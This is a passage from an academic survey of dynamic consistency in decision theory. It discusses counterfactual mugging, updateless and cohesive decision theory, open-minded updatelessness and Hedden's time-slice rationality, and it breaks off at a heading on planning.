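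Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose by one act of retaliation and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. The farmer can likewise keep a promise that turns out badly if promises of that kind have served him well overall. The remedy does not cover what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats. If such a threat failed, the loss from carrying it out would exceed anything the whole policy could gain. A rational agent could not carry it out, and so could not sincerely make it, even if it would almost certainly work. Gauthier grants that some agents will do worse for this reason, and concludes that no account of reasons can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time.

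## Counterfactual mugging and choosing by policy

Unlike the hitchhiker, who pays the driver after being rescued, the agent in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is asked to pay for a benefit that she has not received and never will. An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have worked out whether she would pay when asked after tails, and would have given her $10,000 if and only if she would. She had never heard of this arrangement before, and she will never meet Omega again.

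| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy on average as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

Once the coin has landed tails, she should refuse to pay according to both CDT and EDT. Paying cannot bring her the $10,000, and it isn't evidence that she will get it, because she knows how the coin landed. Yet *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that an agreement to pay, if someone had proposed one before the toss, would have been rational by both theories. Before the toss, a follower of either theory would have given up to $4,950 for a device that forces her to pay, and after tails she would give up to $100 to have it removed. This reversal occurs even though her desires have not changed and she has updated by conditionalisation.

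Huttegger and Rothfus read plans as indicative conditionals. On this reading, an evidentialist's plan matches her later choice, but only because she now plans to refuse. She would still buy the device, just as she would still pay to keep the box closed in Viewcomb.

### A gain that is known not to be actual

Most hitchhikers who would refuse to pay are left in the desert, so those who would pay are better off on average. But among the people whom Omega asks for money, those who refuse are always $100 richer. Those who would pay do better on average only if we also count the people whose coins landed heads. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore favours paying or refusing depending on whom we compare, and the agent already knows that her coin landed tails.

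Under Gauthier's test, the hitchhiker should pay, but the agent in counterfactual mugging need not, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never been willing to pay. His extension of the test to policies would support paying only if the policy had benefited her on other occasions, and Nesov stipulates that there are none. The puzzle mostly disappears if the offer recurs. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky has argued for paying in that case because it improves the agent's chances in the next round, and a causalist can accept this reason. Nesov also rules out the idea that another version of her collects the prize in a parallel branch of the universe, since the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically all branches.

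One reader of Nesov's post proposed an everyday equivalent. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the sellers come to your door, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel that they owe it to him. Other readers replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want him to do such favours again. These ordinary reasons for feeling that you should repay him don't carry over to Omega. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket.

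### Updateless decision theory

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's case to 19 March 2009. On 13 August, on the same online forum, LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai published a theory on which the agent should pay. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) treats the agent as a program whose input is everything she remembers and perceives, and whose output is her act. In choosing an output, she considers what follows wherever anyone runs that program on that input, or reliably works out what it would return. When the coin lands heads, Omega reliably works out what the program would return for "tails". Her output for "tails" therefore makes a difference in both branches, and she gives each branch its initial probability of ½.

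Dai's theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In its mature form, the agent chooses the function from observations to acts that has the highest expected utility under her starting probabilities. She then does whatever that function specifies for what she observes.

This does not mean that she ignores evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, someone draws it and leaves it out, and she earns a score for accuracy. The best function gives 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, exactly as conditionalisation would. Suppose that her payoff after each observation x depends only on what she does after x. A function f is then worth

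Σ P(x) × U(f(x) given x),

and she maximises this sum by choosing the best act for each x separately. Conditionalising gives the same advice in such cases. In Nesov's case, the payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails, so the sum can't be split up in this way.

Dai's first version was flawed because it had an agent choose the best output for the input it had received, rather than the best function as a whole. Suppose that Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and lets each choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both options look equally good, and the copies will probably break the tie in the same way and get nothing.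 Dai fixed this by having each copy choose a complete function, such as "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", and then carry out its own part.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the corrected theory in one formula. The expected utility of a function f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The program finds the best function, f\*, before it looks at its input. When it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X).

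An agent who follows UDT keeps her plans, because nothing she learns affects her ranking of functions. If paying after tails is part of the best function before the toss, it still is after the toss. She could depart from her plan only if several functions were equally good and she switched between them, which she can avoid by remembering the one she chose. She doesn't need a device that binds her to f\*, since she will follow it anyway. For the same reason, an absent-minded driver who follows UDT keeps the probability of 2/3 that he chose in the bar.

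UDT violates separability. If the tree began after tails, there would be no heads branch and the agent would keep her $100. Machina's agent and the resolute chooser also violate separability, but UDT does so less often. At Raiffa's urn, the prize for an orange ball doesn't depend on what the agent would do if the ball were white, so under UDT that prize doesn't affect her choice when the ball is white. Unlike a resolute chooser, she also doesn't need to have adopted a plan beforehand. She pays Omega even though she first hears of the arrangement after the toss.

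### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule for keeping Eve in Eden, which is to do what she would have bound herself to do, is a similar idea. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every combination of beliefs, desires and options that the agent might have. Its value is

Σ ic(w, under the strategy) × iu(w),

where w runs over possible worlds and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. She performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. In a second version, she uses her current utilities and her current opinion about what her initial credences were.

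The theory permits Eve to stop after some large number of pieces. Meacham notes that the rules of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen can require her to stop, but only if she planned to. His own rule does not depend on plans, foresight or willpower.

Cohesive decision theory has an evidential and a causal version, which differ in how the credence in w takes account of the strategy. Both recommend paying Omega, who makes the prediction after the toss and so after the agent's initial state. They disagree about Newcomb's problem if the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born. The evidential version recommends taking one box, as UDT does, even if both boxes are transparent. The causal version recommends taking both, which is what a causalist who could bind herself at birth would do.

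Meacham acknowledges a less welcome consequence of his theory: the alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she stayed sober should go, even though she expects to drink. Going and not drinking is the best strategy, and the theory evaluates a strategy by assuming that she will follow all of it. McAllister's formula makes the same assumption about f. The assumption is reasonable for a program that will certainly return f\*(X), but a person who relies on it loses the protection that sophisticated choice offers against her own lapses.

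### Choosing a rule and ignoring what one has seen

UDT differs from the standard theories in two ways, since the agent evaluates rules instead of acts and does not condition on her observations. MacDermott and colleagues use their causal graphs to show that the first change achieves almost nothing without the second. Let R be her rule for responding to Omega. If she chooses a rule but conditions on tails, she compares

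E(U given do(R = pay), and tails) = −100

with 0 for refusing, and so she refuses. If she drops the condition, the rule of paying is worth 4,950.

They use this to sort decision theories by whether the agent updates on her observations and by how she evaluates her options. She may condition on each option, consider its physical effects, or consider its effects wherever the same program runs. The last column of the table applies their formulas to Nesov's case.

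| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin | Omega, after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Pay |
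| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

Under updateless CDT, the agent should take one box because, in these graphs, her rule is a cause of the prediction. Under Meacham's causal version, she should choose differently if the prediction was made before her birth, because nothing she does in her lifetime could have influenced it. "Updateless CDT" can therefore refer to different theories, depending on whether an agent's rule counts as having existed before she did.

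Ignoring observations can also save an agent money in the actual world. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this. An evidentialist agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million instead of $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

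Evaluated in advance, a policy of paying costs

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

million dollars on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million. An updateless evidentialist refuses. So does a causalist, for the simpler reason that paying has no useful effect. Someone who finds it absurd to pay Omega may still think that an evidentialist should choose by policy here.

### Two sequential versions of EDT

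An evidentialist can take her whole policy into account without becoming updateless. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes two natural ways to extend EDT to agents that alternate between acting and observing. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and its next act. A policy-evidential agent also treats as evidence everything it would do later, including in situations it may never reach. CDT has only one extension, because a CDT agent does not treat its own acts as evidence about their causes, so its planned acts give it no further evidence.

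They illustrate the difference with a parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent skips the doctor, it may meet a kitten. Petting the kitten would be pleasant but would be evidence of infection, so neither evidential agent would do it. The policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence from the start that it is probably healthy, so it saves the doctor's fee. The action-evidential agent has no such evidence before it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The causal agent also sees the doctor, but it would pet a kitten if it met one.

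Both evidential agents condition on what has already happened, so both would refuse Omega. Both also avoid looking into the opaque box, like the evidentialist in Viewcomb. Yet Everitt and colleagues define both theories so that the agent's policy is time consistent, meaning that it always prescribes the act that looks best at the time. A sophisticated chooser is consistent in this way, because she makes only plans that she will want to carry out. UDT is consistent because the agent always judges her plans from the same standpoint.

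*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes artificial agents that model themselves as part of the universe they predict, and classifies its theory as action-evidential. Each agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it is in, which lets it cooperate with similar agents much as FDT recommends. But once such an agent has conditioned on the coin landing tails, it will not pay Omega.

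*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among whole policies at every step. The agent considers a set of possible environments, which in Newcomb-like problems may depend on the policy, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. It revises its beliefs after each observation. Whether such an agent would pay Omega depends on whether the revision keeps track of payoffs in branches the observation has ruled out.

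### Which starting point counts

UDT and cohesive decision theory both need starting probabilities, and it is hard to say which ones to use. Meacham considers the agent's first credences but finds the choice arbitrary, since one could just as well use her last. Suppose someone builds an agent after the toss, and its memory already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Judged by its first credences, this agent should refuse to pay, whereas an otherwise identical agent that was told the result a minute ago should pay.

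Meacham prefers to use what he calls ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Both agents would then pay. Philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational ur-prior. If there are many, different people may have reason to respond to Omega differently. Meacham also reports a suggestion to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

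An agent with no evidence doesn't know that Omega exists, and this affects which policy is better. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a rival called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. Then a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

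Some readers replied that No-mega is irrelevant because the agent knows she is facing Omega. But she also knows that the coin landed tails. The figure of $4,950 comes from taking Omega's offer as given and the toss as undecided, and UDT gives no reason to treat these two facts differently. A stricter defender can say that she should take neither as given, and should pay if predictors who reward payers are sufficiently more common than predictors who punish them. That is consistent, but then UDT does not imply that she should pay Omega without a further assumption about which predictors are likely.

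Meacham also answers the question of why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the question assumes the theory he is rejecting. He thinks a decision theory is justified by giving intuitively correct advice. This is a fair reply in Eve's case, where nearly everyone thinks she should stop, but it gives little support to paying Omega, which even people drawn to the calculation find strange.

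### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent's starting probabilities may leave out something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that AI systems might commit to policies before they have thought of the relevant possibilities. Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. The predictor moves first, having perfectly foreseen how Alice will respond. It swerves if it expects her to dare whatever it does, and dares if it expects her to swerve in response.

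Alice therefore adopts the policy of always daring. Then she sees the predictor dare, and she considers for the first time that it may be a reckless predictor that dares no matter what.

| Alice's policy | Ordinary predictor | Reckless predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

If Alice had thought of reckless predictors at the start and given them a probability above 0.1, she would have chosen to swerve. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to her original policy. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and follows the policy that would have been best given those probabilities. If Alice now thinks she should have given each kind of predictor a probability of ½, daring has an expected value of −5 and swerving −1,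 so she swerves.

Open-mindedness makes Alice exploitable. An ordinary predictor can foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of reckless predictors and swerve, so it dares. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy is guaranteed to be both safe from this kind of exploitation and optimal by the agent's revised starting probabilities, and they prefer optimality.

Alice might try to avoid the problem by giving some probability at the start to "something I haven't thought of". According to a reply in the discussion of *open minded updatelessness*, this would reduce the risk of bad commitments. But Alice must still decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurs to her.

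Only closed-minded agents are certain to keep their plans. UDT therefore guarantees consistency only for an agent who thought of every possibility at the start. An agent who missed some has to choose between keeping her plans and using what she has since realised.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with an agent who faces counterfactual mugging repeatedly on the same coin toss. If each request comes with its own $10,000 prize for heads, the calculation before the toss favours paying every time. After fifty requests she has lost $5,000, though she has known since the first request that the coin landed tails. The loss is only fifty times the original $100, but its size makes it harder to dismiss the idea that she should at some point stop caring about what would have happened on heads.

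### Uncertainty about logical facts

Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega looks up whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives each answer a probability of ½, and a policy of paying looks as good as before. If she had calculated it first, she would have known one of the branches was impossible. UDT requires her to use her starting probabilities but does not specify how much mathematics they should include. She refuses to pay if they include all of it and pays if they include very little, but in the second case she must evaluate her policies without the mathematics she has since worked out.

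Dai recognised in his first post that he had no account of uncertainty about mathematics, so he assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities. The function M in McAllister's formula has the same gap. It requires her to know what would happen if her program returned something it does not return, which is a contradiction if the program is deterministic. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover such logical effects by observation and experiment. They suggest updateless EDT as a substitute, because it needs only ordinary correlations between rules and outcomes and rarely leads to a different choice.

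In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists several such problems and regards most of them as wide open. One is that it is unclear how people should reason about what else depends on their decisions. A program with access to its own code can do this by treating its decisions as well-defined mathematical facts, but people have no such access.

### Agents who never committed themselves

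Even with agreed starting probabilities, someone can accept that before the toss she would have committed to paying, but deny that this gives her a reason to pay now. When Omega asks her for the money, refusing leaves her richer than paying would, so unlike the two-boxer in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, she does not have to explain why irrational people end up richer.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that the reason to pay comes from outside decision theory, as something like cooperation with one's past self. This makes the advice more familiar, since many people feel bound by their past resolutions. But Nesov's agent never resolved to pay, because her past self had never heard of Omega. She would be honouring a request that her past self would have made if it had known more.

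In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based version of CDT that sometimes does not condition on what the agent has observed. He argues that this is necessary to account properly for predictors and simulations, and that it is an advantage when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. The point about assurances applies to the hitchhiker problem but not to counterfactual mugging, where the agent has given Omega no assurance.

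Simulations offer a more direct reason to pay. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating her in detail, she may be the simulated person, in which case the coin really landed heads and her answer determines whether the real one gets $10,000. If she cares about the real person as much as herself, even a causalist should pay if the probability that she is simulated exceeds about 1%. The argument assumes that the simulated person would be conscious and would hear something false about the coin. It also replaces Nesov's question with an easier one, because her payment may then cause a gain in the actual world.

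A variant of the case is harder for the causalist. Omega now asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if she would also have paid after the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. A causalist refuses after either result, because her present choice has no effect on what she would have done after the other one, and so she forgoes a sure gain. An evidentialist can pay without being updateless, since her willingness to pay now is good evidence that she would have paid after the other result. The variant is therefore an argument against CDT, but it does not show that an agent should care about a branch in which she can no longer gain anything.

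A designer who expects her machine to meet reliable predictors has an ordinary causal reason to build one that pays. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares theories by the average utility an agent would get if someone set its theory to each of them, allowing that the predictor may respond to the theory. If Omega's prediction depends entirely on the theory, one that recommends paying earns the agent $4,950 on average. If the prediction doesn't depend on the theory at all, paying costs $50 on average and brings no benefit. One suggestion in the discussion of Dai's first post was that the machine should do what its creator would have wanted. That would also settle which starting point it should use, because it would use the designer's beliefs when she wrote the program, but a person whom nobody designed has no comparable moment to use.

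## Whether earlier and later selves must agree

An agent who follows UDT never needs a device to bind her later self. Causalists and evidentialists sometimes need one, though mostly in different problems from each other. In the table below, the policy chooser acts on the policy that looked best before she observed anything, and "CDT" means the orthodox theory, which does not require acts to be ratifiable. An agent keeps her plan if she acts as she would have bound herself to act at the start, had binding been free. The last column shows what agents who break their plans lose compared with another option they had.

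| Case | CDT | EDT | Policy chooser | Who breaks the plan | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem, announced before the forecast | Pays for a device, takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box | CDT | Price of the device, certain |
| Newcomb Insurance | Both boxes, bets on the predictor | One box, bets on the predictor | One box, bets on the predictor | CDT | $40, certain |
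| Adversarial Offer with an opt-out | Pays to cancel the offer | Buys nothing | Buys nothing | CDT | $0.20, certain |
| Two Rooms | Takes the $35 | Takes the $40 envelope | Takes the $40 envelope | CDT | $5, certain |
| Utility Cycle | Pays to change the order | Does not pay | Does not pay | CDT | $60, certain |
| Viewcomb | Looks, takes both boxes | Pays not to look, takes one | Takes one box, looking or not | EDT | The fee, certain |
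| Newcomb Coin Toss | Looks, takes the box for free | Pays not to look | Looks, takes the box for free | EDT | $2,000, certain |
| Beauty in coloured rooms | Declines the second bet | Accepts every bet | Declines the second bet | EDT | 2, certain |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keeps the $1,000 | Keeps the $1,000 | Pays | CDT and EDT | $979,010, expected |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | CDT and EDT | $4,950, expected |

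Where only one theory fails, the loss is certain, because the other course would have been better no matter how the predictions and coins turned out. By this standard, everyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem also gives up $1,000 for certain. The table omits this loss because an evidentialist who takes one box is following her plan.

Where both theories fail, the agent loses only in expectation, and only as judged from a point she has already passed. In counterfactual mugging, a policy chooser who keeps to her plan pays $100 that she will never recover.

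### What the failures have in common

All the agents who break their plans can foresee that they will later judge an act by a different standard, and none of them can make the later choice in advance. Being unable to choose in advance causes trouble only if the standard will change. The woman with the job offer cannot make next week's choice today either, but she has no reason to fear it, because she will judge it by the same standard.

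The saver, Ulysses and Strotz's discounter disagree with their later selves because what they want changes. A person about to take the drug LSQ disagrees with her later self because her beliefs will change without evidence. Neither explanation applies to the Newcomb-like cases. In most of them, the agent either loses her influence over a prediction or gains evidence. In Newcomb Insurance, as Ahmed stresses, that evidence comes from her own choice. In Adversarial Offer and Two Rooms, the only change is that a future act becomes a present one.

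Hedden finds a single structure behind many cases of foreseeable loss, including Satan's Apple and the Dutch book over time. His simplest example is Parfit's Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist of 20 who knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a binding contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. The two gifts would cancel out, so his younger and older selves would both rather keep the money than have both gifts made. But each prefers to make his own gift whatever the other does.

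Hedden calls a series of acts tragic if the agent prefers some other possible series at every moment. He compares such cases to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two selves and thinks neither self need be irrational.

Newcomb Insurance has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but Adversarial Offer does not. A prisoner defects no matter what he expects his partner to do, whereas the buyer in Adversarial Offer pays on Monday only because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday. So the comparison with prisoners does not excuse every agent in the table.

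### A problem for more than two theories

If every reasonable theory is dynamically inconsistent, inconsistency is a poor reason to reject any one of them. In *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice*, Rothfus (2024) argues that the epistemic assumptions supporting the charge of dynamic inconsistency against CDT and EDT also make every other theory that satisfies two attractive postulates dynamically inconsistent. A critic who accepts those assumptions therefore cannot offer a consistent replacement without giving up one of the postulates.

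PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists a forthcoming paper of Rothfus's, *Deference and Decision*, which proves another result of this kind. It concerns two principles:

- An agent should never use the value of events that are inconsistent with her evidence to assess what to do.
- If she knows what a better informed version of herself would do, she should already do the same.

No theory that agrees with EDT and CDT whenever they agree with each other can satisfy both.

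The evidentialist in Viewcomb violates the second principle. She knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw inside, yet she takes only one while the box is closed. UDT violates the first principle, because it counts the $10,000 that Omega would have paid after heads, although the agent knows that the coin landed tails. The theorem also does not cover UDT, since UDT recommends paying Omega when CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

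Someone who wants to keep both principles must therefore disagree with CDT and EDT even where the two theories agree. This is a serious drawback, because the theories agree, and seem to be right, about most ordinary decisions. The alternative is to decide which principle matters less. The first seems harder to give up for an agent who wants to do well in the actual world.

### Rationality at a time

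Another response is to stop demanding that earlier and later selves agree. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that the attitudes a person ought to have at a given time do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. He also argues that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should count in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment, and for Hedden, two time-slices of one person are rationally related in the same way as time-slices of two people.

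This seems to conflict with common sense. Hedden imagines a physicist, Frank, who believes in many universes at breakfast, switches to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics by mid-morning, and changes his mind twice more by the end of tea, all without new evidence. He also imagines a conference where physicists hold the same variety of opinions. Frank is plainly irrational, but the physicists may not be. The natural explanation is that a person owes her other selves a consistency that she does not owe to strangers. Hedden instead attributes the difference to evidence, which varies among the physicists but stays the same for Frank all day.

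His main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman, vaporises her, and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. If the duplicate in Los Angeles then learns something new, her present evidence is enough to work out what she should believe, without settling that dispute. Conditionalisation does not fit this judgement, because it makes the duplicate's probabilities depend on the original woman's only if they are the same person.

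A defender of conditionalisation could replace identity with psychological continuity, which the duplicate clearly has. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how an updating rule could take account of those degrees. He also asks why continuity with some earlier person should matter to what the evidence supports.

He also argues that being rational means believing and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which depends only on one's present state of mind. The traveller who reaches Shangri La is therefore right to be unsure which route he took, even though he was certain on the way.

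To explain what is wrong with Frank, Hedden proposes that any body of evidence supports exactly one state of opinion. Let P be the uniquely rational probabilities to have before any evidence. Someone whose total evidence is E should give a hypothesis H the probability P(H given E). If she later learns F, she should give H the probability P(H given E and F), the same probability she would get by conditionalising her earlier probabilities on F. As long as she forgets nothing, her opinions at different times fit together, although no rule requires them to.

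This also accounts for the woman with the odd rule about the wind. If the evidence supports a 0.4 probability of strong wind once it is raining, her 0.2 is a mistake on the day she holds it, whether or not a trader has sold her any tickets.

This explanation assumes that the same evidence never permits two opinions. Yet jurors who hear the same testimony disagree, and palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, without anyone seeming unreasonable. Hedden answers that jurors also have different memories and background knowledge, and that a person can fall short of ideal rationality without being foolish. He concedes that nobody has derived the right starting probabilities from a few formal principles. He relies instead on standards such as simplicity and explanatory power, and suggests that where these conflict, a person should have a range of probabilities rather than pick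 one.

Without that claim, defenders of time-slice rationality have a weaker answer to Frank's case. They can say that at each moment he ought not to be disposed to abandon his present opinions for no reason. Hedden admits that this may sometimes permit large swings in opinion, because a person can have a disposition and still fail to act on it.

The explanation does not extend to preferences. Hedden accepts that rationality does not require anyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, so there is no single correct set of tastes that would keep a person's choices consistent over time. If cyclic preferences are irrational, he says, a separate principle must forbid them. Such a principle applies to the preferences someone has at one time, and the nobleman could satisfy it both when young and when old.

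### What counts as an option

In his 2012 thesis, Hedden also argues against inferring irrationality from a foreseeable loss. He reconstructs the inference as relying on the principle that preferences are irrational if, in some situation, they leave the agent unable to avoid doing something she ought not to do. The nobleman's preferences appear to do this, because he ought to make the gift at 20, he ought to make the other gift at 60, and he ought not to do both.

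Hedden denies that the nobleman is obliged to avoid doing both. He argues that a person can be obliged to do or avoid only what is an option for her, and that a series of acts spread over time is not an option. He counts an act as an option only if the agent can do it and believes both that she can and that it is fully under her control. Which options she has must also depend only on her present beliefs and desires.

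Hedden gives the example of a hiker who reaches a swollen creek. She could get across, but she seriously doubts it, so it would not be irrational for her to look for another crossing. Suppose a second hiker has exactly the same beliefs and desires but could not get across. If fording the creek were an option for only the first hiker, rationality might require the two to act differently even though the situation looks the same to both. Hedden concludes that options are decisions, since each hiker can decide to try to cross whether or not she would succeed.

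On this view, the nobleman can decide at 20 whether to sign the contract, but he cannot make the decision he will face at 60. Each decision may be rational even if together they lead to a loss he foresaw. Hedden says the same of someone who turns down an invitation because she has good evidence that she would put off the work if she accepted. If that evidence is misleading through no fault of hers, she has done nothing irrational, even though accepting and then doing the work would have been better.

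He adds that whether an attitude is harmful is a poor test of whether it is irrational. Psychologists have found that people with an inflated view of their own talents tend to be happier and more successful, but this does not make an accurate view irrational. Philosophers also apply the test unevenly. Many condemn cyclic preferences for leading to foreseeable losses, but few object to Eve's desire for more apple on that ground.

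Hedden's argument defends the victims of money pumps and Dutch books over time against the criticism that their choices are irrational as a sequence. It helps causalists less, because some objections to CDT concern a single decision, such as Tuesday's purchase in Adversarial Offer, or a single preference, such as the one between the two rooms in Spencer's case. Someone who rejects every requirement on sequences still has to say whether such a decision or preference is rational.

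### An argument against updateless choice

In an online essay, DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless decision theory. Suppose someone thinks about the transparent boxes in the morning and faces them in the afternoon. In the morning, she would benefit if the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000. In the afternoon, she can see what the boxes contain, and nothing she does will make the million more likely to be there. DiGiovanni treats her morning and afternoon selves as separate decision-makers with the same values and different evidence. On this view, the morning self should bind the afternoon self if she can, but she does not need an updateless theory to do so. Merely intending to take one box does not bind the afternoon self, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it.

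One might object that if intentions never carried over, nobody could rationally do anything, since every act follows its intention by at least a moment. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary cases either the agent learns nothing relevant in between, or the intention already settles what she will do. Everyday willpower is not a counterexample either. When someone has resolved to go to the gym, momentum and the hope of getting fit usually make going more attractive than staying at home when the time comes. Someone who has promised to keep a secret has a conscience that gives her a reason to keep it. It is much harder to make oneself prefer taking one box while looking at the money in the other.

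The strongest argument on the other side comes from cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, suspects that an attractive version of EDT would require something like following the policy one would have wanted to commit to. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, Carlsmith asks why a hitchhiker who would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm in town unless he pays doesn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this with asking why the hitchhiker's mother, who values his life as much as he does, doesn't burn $5 when a frail and harmless driver demands it after the rescue.

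The comparison makes paying look pointless partly because it leaves out the forecast. If the driver had rescued the son only after foreseeing that his mother would burn the money, she would be in the same position as the hitchhiker. Followers of FDT would accept that she should burn it. DiGiovanni does show that sharing someone's aims is not by itself a reason to carry out their plans.

*Functional Decision Theory* offers a different test, which is whether people would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows a given theory. Whatever theory they hold themselves, they should be glad if she follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. It would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. DiGiovanni can accept that the news is good, because he grants that it may be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance. But he thinks people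 also appeal to this justification in cases it does not cover, including some that involve facts about which no earlier self was uncertain, such as the agent's own existence. He also worries that people overestimate the power of their intentions, and so may later give up money to honor a commitment that they never really made and that no predictor rewarded.

Time-slice rationality does not favour CDT over every rival. As a reader of the essay points out, it is also compatible with a version of FDT that gives weight only to branches the agent's present evidence leaves open.

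### Reasoning takes time

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) compares Hedden's reasoning with Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because at each instant it only occupies its own space. He mistakenly looked for motion within an instant, when it takes place over an interval. Podgorski grants that what a person should believe at a moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment, but he denies that this is all there is to rationality. Some rational requirements are like a police officer's order not to move, which nobody can disobey in a single instant.

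Podgorski holds that these requirements govern processes such as reasoning, not mere changes of opinion. A series of lightning strikes to the head could change someone's probabilities exactly as conditionalisation requires, but she would not have reasoned well. People also need at least a little time to respond to evidence, so a person starts to form a belief before she has it. Whether she formed it rationally is a question about the whole interval.

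The duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco are not a problem for this view, because it concerns how some mental states cause others, and that does not depend on whether the woman in New York survived. Podgorski can also say why psychological continuity should matter to rationality, since continuity consists of the causal connections that his requirements are about.

In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing. He allows that processes such as reasoning may be subject to requirements, as long as these derive from more fundamental requirements on a person's state at a single time.

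Even if Podgorski is right, dynamic consistency does not follow. The buyer's reasoning on Monday and his reasoning on Tuesday would be separate processes, and both could be sound by the standards of CDT. To find a fault that spans the two days, a critic would have to treat making a plan and carrying it out as a single process. Philosophers who think of people as planners come close to doing this.

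### Planning and self-government

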